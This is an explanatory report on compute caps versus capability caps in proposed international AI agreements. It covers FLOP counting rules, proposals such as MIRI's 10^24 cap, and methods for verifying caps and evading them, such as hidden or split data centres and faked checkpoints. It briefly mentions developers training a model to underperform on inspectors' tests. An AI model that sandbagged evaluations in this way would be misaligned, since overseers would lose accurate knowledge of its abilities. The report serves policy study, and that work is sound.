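# Capability limits and compute limits in AI agreements

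## What would an AI agreement limit?

Under proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), states would restrict the development of the most powerful AI models, including those that private companies build on their territory. Drafters have to decide what the restriction applies to. A *compute limit* restricts what goes into training a model, which could be the number of arithmetic operations performed, the number of chips held, or the share of those chips used for a certain kind of work. A *capability limit* restricts what the finished model can do, such as carry out a specified cyberattack unaided. The choice shapes most of the enforcement, because inspectors would count hardware and check how its owners use it under a compute limit, but would have to test models under a capability limit.

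### How developers make a model

The models in question, such as those behind ChatGPT, consist of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with a user's input to calculate an output. In *pre-training*, the developer starts with random weights and runs text, code and images through the program. At each step, the program predicts the next fragment of text, compares its prediction with the actual next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires considerable knowledge of chemistry, programming and law.

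*Post-training* is any further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program or a person can score, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing faulty software, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A *training run* is one continuous effort to produce a model, from first data to finished weights. *Inference* is running the model afterwards to produce answers or actions. Inference also takes computation, and a model often does better on a hard problem when it uses more computation to work through intermediate steps. A rule that covers only training does not limit this source of ability.

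Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP here means a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) at the precision common in training, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that peak. At that pace, 10,000 H100s take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 take the same time to reach 10^26. Since data centres hold many kinds of chip, analysts convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

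A *capability* is something a model can do when a competent person sets it up to do it, which can differ from what the model does by default. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but the relevant knowledge may remain in the weights, available to anyone who removes the refusals. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's capabilities by inspecting its weights, so developers use *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can or will do. The results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability with tools, prompts or extra training.

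More FLOP has generally meant more capability, but *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods and data, keeps lowering the FLOP needed for a given ability.

### Verification between states that distrust each other

A regulator can demand documents from a company in its own country, fine it and take it to court, but nobody has these powers over a rival state. Verification between rivals therefore depends on the evidence they agree to let each other collect and on what each can learn through its own satellites, spies and other means. Verification is adequate if it would reveal a significant breach in time to respond, without frequent false accusations and without exposing more secrets than the inspected side will accept. The last condition is hard to meet in AI because the weights and training methods that an inspector might want to see are commercially valuable and of military interest.

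Few manufacturers can make advanced chips, and running them in large numbers requires buildings, electricity and cooling. The main worry under a compute limit is a *hidden facility*, an undeclared site with enough chips to break the agreement. A capability limit applies to the model itself, which is a file that its owner can copy to portable storage or train further after an inspection.

### Caps and triggers

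A *cap* is a level above which the agreement forbids an activity. A *trigger* is a level above which duties such as reporting, testing or monitoring begin. Either can be based on compute or capability, as these invented clauses show.

| | Cap | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute limit** | No party may allow a training run above an agreed FLOP total. | A developer must notify an inspectorate before any training run above an agreed FLOP total. |
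| **Capability limit** | No party may allow a model that can carry out a specified cyberattack unaided. | A developer whose model can give expert help with a biological weapon must secure the weights and admit outside testers. |

Discussions of AI "thresholds" often confuse caps with triggers, which is a serious mistake because a cap needs a much better measure. If a threshold set in FLOP catches some harmless models, a trigger makes their developers fill in forms and pay for tests, while a cap bans the models. Drafters can therefore set a trigger low as a precaution, but each time they lower a cap, they forbid more research.

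### What domestic rules already contain

Compute triggers are already law in the European Union and in California. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge, the article adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. Its other duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity.

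The EU's compute threshold is formally a rebuttable proxy for a capability threshold. The developer of a model above it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other evidence, and it may amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers cannot rebut this classification. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers the thresholds they use to judge whether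 a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. California therefore uses compute to decide which developers to regulate, but lets each large developer write its own capability thresholds. Neither law forbids anyone to train a larger model.

Several companies set capability thresholds before any law required them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework naming abilities, in fields such as cyberattack and biological weapons, that require stricter safeguards. The thresholds act mainly as triggers for those safeguards, and each company usually runs its own tests and can revise the wording of its thresholds.

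American export controls are the nearest thing to a compute cap between states, but China never agreed to them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the controls with measures covering chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A limit on the chips a country buys achieves little if its companies can rent the same chips abroad. Bessent also spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. An agreed compute limit would have to count Chinese-made chips too, which would be very hard without Chinese cooperation.

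### Where diplomacy stands

No binding treaty contains a compute limit or a capability limit. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in their use of AI, but it sets neither kind of limit.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' official texts. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage commits either country to any limits. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The American text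 also uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, a term the White House has adopted from President Donald Trump. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote of SI before the summit that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

Even an incident channel needs a threshold for reporting incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree when to notify each other. He thought a likely case was an autonomous AI agent (a model that acts over many steps without supervision) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.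 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

Both suggestions are triggers defined by events that have already happened. Because they don't restrict any developer's work in advance, they are probably easier to negotiate than a limit on compute or capability, but they also prevent little by themselves. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

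In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to slow development, and he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing methods could still help those who want a capability limit later, because such a limit would be hard to enforce if each country tested models in its own way.

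Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, although the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in none of the written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers only how AI is used, so a state could honour it while training a model of any size or ability. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of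 globalist regulation" of AI.

On 24 November, the law scholar Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. He wrote that the dialogue's November round was still to come, and the Taiwanese outlet UDN gave the date as the 27th in its report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day and, if they did, what they agreed.

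### Four tests for comparing the limits

Neither kind of limit has been tested in an AI treaty, so each has to be judged on how it would perform. The most basic test is *measurability*. Inspectors need to determine whether a party is over the limit, early enough to act and accurately enough given what is at stake. Compute can be counted in FLOP, though the developer usually does the counting. Capability tests can miss what a model is able to do if the testers don't elicit it well.

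*Robustness to algorithmic progress* is how well a limit holds up after the agreement is signed, as AI methods improve. A fixed FLOP limit will allow more capable models over time, so someone must have the authority to lower it. A ban on a specific capability does not loosen in this way, but the tests for that capability can go out of date.

*Resistance to gaming* is how hard it is to follow the wording of an agreement while still obtaining what it was meant to prevent. A developer under a compute limit might shift work from training to inference. A developer under a capability limit might train its model to do badly on the inspectors' tests.

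The last test is *available expertise*, meaning whether enough people can do the checking and would be accepted by both sides. Customs officers, auditors and arms inspectors already do work similar to counting chips and auditing data centres, though the technical side would be new to most of them. Evaluating the most advanced models for dangerous abilities is a new field, and many of its specialists work for the companies whose models they would have to judge.

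## How is training compute counted, and where would a cap be set?

Developers estimate the FLOP used to train a model, since the finished model contains no record of it. They base the estimate either on the size of the model and the amount of training data, or on the number of chips they used and how long the chips ran. The EU's compute trigger already requires these estimates, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to make them. Treaty drafters would probably borrow from these rules, but the Commission wrote them for a trigger, and a cap would need stricter rules in several places.

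### The two methods

For many language models, the European Commission approximates training compute from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the total in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, here meaning the model's weights. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the developer trains the model on. The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. Tracing the error back through the model and working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

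The formula suits "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their weights for each token. For these, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, counts only the active weights. If a model uses 20 billion of its 100 billion weights for each token, it counts as using a fifth as much compute as a dense model of the same size trained on the same data.

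The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates of the run has to guess it, and the highest plausible guess is three times the lowest.

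### One model counted both ways

Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the architecture method.

Suppose the developer uses 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^17 operations a second, so a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes a little over 11 million seconds, or about 130 days. An auditor who could confirm the chips, the dates and the utilisation would calculate the same total.

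That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the model still needs post-training. If this takes another 15%, it adds 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP and about 20 days on the same chips, bringing the total to 1.035 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The 15% is realistic. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1% as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3 405B as to pre-train it, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

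The example exceeds the threshold by 3.5%, but the methods aren't that precise. The European Commission accepts any estimate the developer believes is accurate within 30%, so the developer of this model could honestly report anything from about 8 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). A large gap between the figures would give the regulator a reason to look closer.

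Under a cap, an error of this size could determine whether the model is legal, so the parties would have to agree in advance whether to count the uncertainty for or against the developer. If they applied a 10^25 cap to the top of a 30% error range, developers could plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24.

Developers can do both calculations before training starts, since they have to choose the model's size and reserve the chips in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify the regulator three or four weeks before training. Under a cap, inspectors could use that notice to stop an excessive run before it begins.

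### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and in particular all compute that directly updates its weights. The Commission gives examples but no complete list, because training methods change too quickly.

The Commission's counting rules don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule covers it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating them can take far more compute than the learning. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They would count the generation too, because the games depended on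 the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The Commission does exempt the training of reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text unless the text is publicly available, in which case it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Discarded text also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out any synthetic data that could also train other models, since a company that makes its own data would otherwise have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities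 to count.

The Commission also does not count the compute used to train a "parent" model when a developer trains a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. A model counted at 10^24 FLOP may therefore get much of its ability from a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP.

The Commission's rules don't count compute spent on evaluations, or on exploratory research and failed experiments whose only benefit is what people learned from them. This makes sense for a law about models that companies put on the market. A treaty against dangerous training would need a different rule, because a run that goes over the cap has already created the danger, even if the developer later deletes the result.

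**Numerical precision.** Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the number of operations they can perform per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues agree with this approach because models trained with the same FLOP at different precisions differ only slightly in ability. Precision matters more for a limit on chips. With 8-bit arithmetic and the same utilisation, the 2,000 H100s in the example would finish pre-training in about 65 days instead of 130. If drafters based a chip limit on 16-bit speeds, developers could get twice the intended FLOP by training in 8-bit.

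**Changes to an existing model.** Under the Commission's rules, anything the original developer does to a model after starting the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model, so its compute total can only rise. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the model in the example. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present.

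Training compute is harder to count for combined models. If a developer builds a mixture of experts out of ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10^25, because combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They acknowledge that developers might exploit this to hide FLOP. The Commission's rule looks safer for a cap, even though it overstates what such a model can do.

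### Caps in four proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a compute cap. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The other three proposals with a cap, all from 2025, are *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

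| Proposal | Cap on training | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Limits on chips or computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, and 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, cap at 10^19 |
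| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, cap at 10^20 |

The example model, at 1.035 × 10^25 FLOP, would be illegal under both MIRI's draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap, though it exceeds the second cap by less than the counting error. Under the other two proposals, its developer would need a licence. Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly 40 times MIRI's cap. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run about 26 times as large as Llama's.

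The speed limits also restrict training. Miotti and colleagues propose the same cap on total FLOP as Aguirre, but their lower speed limit would make it much harder to reach. At 10^19 FLOP per second, about the full speed of 10,000 H100s, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, compared with less than four months at 10^20. Miotti and colleagues also require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of the FLOP involved.

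Regulators can base a compute threshold on existing models. The EU treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties than the 10^25 threshold. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academics and nonprofits had trained purely for research, weren't representative. Erben and colleagues advise raising the 10^25 threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

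Counting training compute and setting a cap both involve deciding which developers a regulator should scrutinize. To set a cap, the parties also need to judge how much compute would be dangerous.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would be exempt from these requirements. Existing models of any size could stay in use. The parties could change the thresholds and make exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

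In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's team says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but thinks that tests of a finished model may come too late. It wants the world to keep the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing catastrophic risk, but admits that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notably dangerous system.

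Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's errors in guessing the next token will fall as its developer adds compute. MIRI sees two problems with using them to decide where to set a cap. Someone would have to work out which real abilities correspond to a given error rate, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, when both are improving quickly.

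The team therefore describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It argues for a low cap by comparing the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also thinks current models may be close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies say they can no longer rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

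If the cliff exists and may be near, this is a good argument for a low cap, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. The choice of 10^24 seems to be based on experience with existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and the team doesn't consider even today's larger models dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap of 10^24 is a quarter of what R1 took, which looks like a reasonable safety margin.

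The team expects the agreement to take one or two years to start, and the margin may not last that long. The compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate the team cites. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match today's R1 after about 15 months. The team accepts that models trained at the cap will become more capable before the agreement starts, and says negotiators should deliberate much more over what the cap should be.

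A low cap also has drawbacks. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would reach well beyond the largest companies. A run of that size on 1,000 chips is also much harder to detect than one of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, though the team decided not to give this much weight.

MIRI would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP because existing models would stay in use. Without that limit, a developer could keep improving a model trained with far more compute than the cap allows. If DeepSeek spent 20% of R1's compute on post-training, that was about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit. Erben and colleagues' rough estimate for fine-tuning Llama 3 405B is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, also over the limit. Developers could still adapt large models to new uses, but they probably couldn't repeat the kind of training that gave R1 its reasoning ability.

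MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't cross it by accident. One H100 at 40% utilisation would take over nine months to reach it. Above the threshold, inspectors would check that developers use only algorithms that predate the agreement. For training below it, MIRI is also betting that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

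### What 16 chips can do

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. MIRI calculates that they would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would be longer than any previous training run and might be noticed.

That figure is right if the chips run at their full 16-bit speed for the whole two years, which they wouldn't in practice. At 40% utilisation, they would need about five years. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, and 50% utilisation, they would again need 730 days. Scher and colleagues use those two assumptions in their cost estimates, so this figure may be based on them too.

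On either calculation, 16 chips are a poor way to reach the cap, but they can easily pass the lower thresholds. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and about 2 × 10^23 in a year. The yearly total is 20 times the level at which monitoring is supposed to start, and the cluster is small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, so its second gamble has to hold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP as well as at 10^22.

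## Can inspectors check a compute cap?

A compute cap depends on FLOP estimates that developers make themselves. Inspectors from a rival state would have to confirm these estimates and get some assurance that nobody in the country was training an undeclared model. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: monitoring the chips a country has declared, tracking new chips from the factory to make sure they go to declared sites, and finding hidden facilities.

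A country that wants to cheat will look for the task that inspectors do worst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the overall chance of detecting a violation as roughly the chance of detecting it at the weakest part of the inspection system. Good monitoring of declared data centres does little good if a party can train the same model in a secret warehouse.

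### Watching declared chips

To check a compute cap, inspectors can account for the chip-hours at a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this method "compute accounting". A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 79% of the site's year. If the owner can prove that more than 21% of the chip-hours went to permitted work or were idle, too few remain for the run. But a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule it out.

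The accounting starts with the owner's logs. For each job, they record which chips ran, for how long, for whom, and with what code and data. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. But the logs alone prove little, because an owner could record a forbidden training run as a weather simulation.

Inspectors can test the logs by re-running some of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspectors choose an interval at random, load the copy saved at its start, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. Yonadav Shavit set out this approach to checking compute rules in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which also proposed tracking chips.

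Inspectors can limit the number of re-runs by choosing intervals at random. If a developer has faked 10% of the intervals and a re-run always exposes a fake, 30 re-runs have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are fake, inspectors need about 300 re-runs for similar confidence.

A re-run may not always expose a fake, because a developer might produce saved copies that pass the check without having done the declared training. That would free its chips for something else. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems. Re-runs also need computers that both sides trust, since the developer's weights and code have to pass through them.

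Even a perfect re-run shows only that a declared job is real. Inspectors can look for other work on the same chips by measuring electricity use. If a developer declares a 30-day job and the re-run suggests that the chips should have finished it in 20 days, the other ten days may have gone to undeclared training. High power use during hours logged as idle would also be suspicious. Power readings can't identify the purpose of the work, because a climate simulation can also keep chips busy for weeks, so inspectors need the re-run to know what readings to expect.

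Network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips, could add more detail. Inspectors can compare the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce. Manufacturers would have to redesign hardware next to the chips or in the same package for the taps to cover all traffic between the chips. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

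The most direct evidence would come from on-chip attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a record of the code and data it ran. Secure boot stops the chip from starting with unapproved software, so its owner can't simply switch the records off. If the hardware were secure, these records could replace much of the other evidence. But the inspected country holds the chips and may have designed them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

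All these methods are harder to defeat if staff might talk, because someone has to falsify the log, tamper with the meter or build the fake training record. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Inspectors could interview such people regularly, and the agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers. A government could respond by using a small, closely watched team, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

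| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Ready now | Doesn't show what the chips compute |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Ready now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Logs and billing records | Already in use at cloud companies | The inspected side writes them |
| Power measurement | Ready for rough checks | Unknown rate of false alarms |
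| Re-running declared work | Needs research | Jointly trusted computers and tests for faked training |
| Network taps | Needs research and new hardware | Full coverage of traffic between chips |
| On-chip attestation | Needs years of development | Security against a state that holds the chips |

Estimates for the hardware differ widely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then another four years before enough chips have them. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor that technicians could add to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

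Meanwhile, commercial versions are advancing. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-signed records of what software an AI agent ran and which policies applied to it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026). TRACE could make signed records a normal part of running AI, but it relies on security features such as AMD's, and nobody has shown that these would withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

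Software that guesses what a chip is doing from its power use, network traffic and memory activity has a similar weakness. According to Ansari, these classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but researchers haven't systematically tested them on deliberately disguised workloads.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting a site's power as a last resort if inspectors can't establish what it is doing. Inspectors can verify that a data centre is off far more easily than they can verify that it is obeying a cap. The threat may encourage owners to cooperate, though few governments would sign an agreement that relied on it often.

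### Tracking new chips

Inspectors can track new chips because few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits.

Inspectors could record an identity number for every AI chip at these few factories and follow the chip through testing, packaging and installation. They would later visit a random sample of chips to check that each was still at its registered location. Cameras could monitor the chips between visits.

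Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. This would reveal only a rough position, which governments may prefer to having inspectors in the building. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

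Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres, with good reason, since only a few factories are involved in making the chips. If tracking works, the number of chips outside the system stops growing, and inspectors need to search only for chips made before tracking began. In the worst case, the parties could halt production at the factories.

Chip production may not stay concentrated as China develops its own chips, and inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories as to TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex. But simpler factories might be enough if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Their analysis leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors, which are too common to track this way.

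### Finding hidden facilities

Chip tracking can't account for chips that left the factory before tracking began. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million. A hidden facility with 10,000 chips would need only 1% of those.

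Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat, and removing that heat usually takes cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and such equipment looks out of place at a building that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

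Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are much less reliable below that. The figure rests on a single open-source analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

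Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

How much this matters depends on the cap. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, while 10,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

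| Cap in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days | H100s needed to reach it in 290 days | Power for the 290-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 MW |

A low cap is harder to police than a high one. Someone with a container of 100 chips could exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, and satellites would probably not detect it. To exceed 10^27 FLOP in the same time, they would need a 100 MW site, which is hard to hide. Under a low cap, inspectors would depend much more on chip records, informants and intelligence agencies.

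Human sources can sometimes reveal data centres that satellites miss. A government might build one underwater or underground, but it would need specialised contractors, any of whom might leak its existence. Small sites are harder to find this way too, since fewer people work on them.

### Spreading a training run over several sites

A violator can spread its chips across many sites. Twenty sites with 500 H100s each have as many chips as one 10 MW data centre, but each site draws only 0.5 MW. Together they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if splitting the work caused no loss of speed, or in 58 days at half that speed.

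Training one model across different sites is slower because the computers have to exchange their changes to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights stored in 16 bits, one full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. Developers can exchange changes less often or compress them, and better methods for doing so make distant sites more useful. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A treaty would make splitting a run more attractive, because a violator would accept slower training to keep the run secret.

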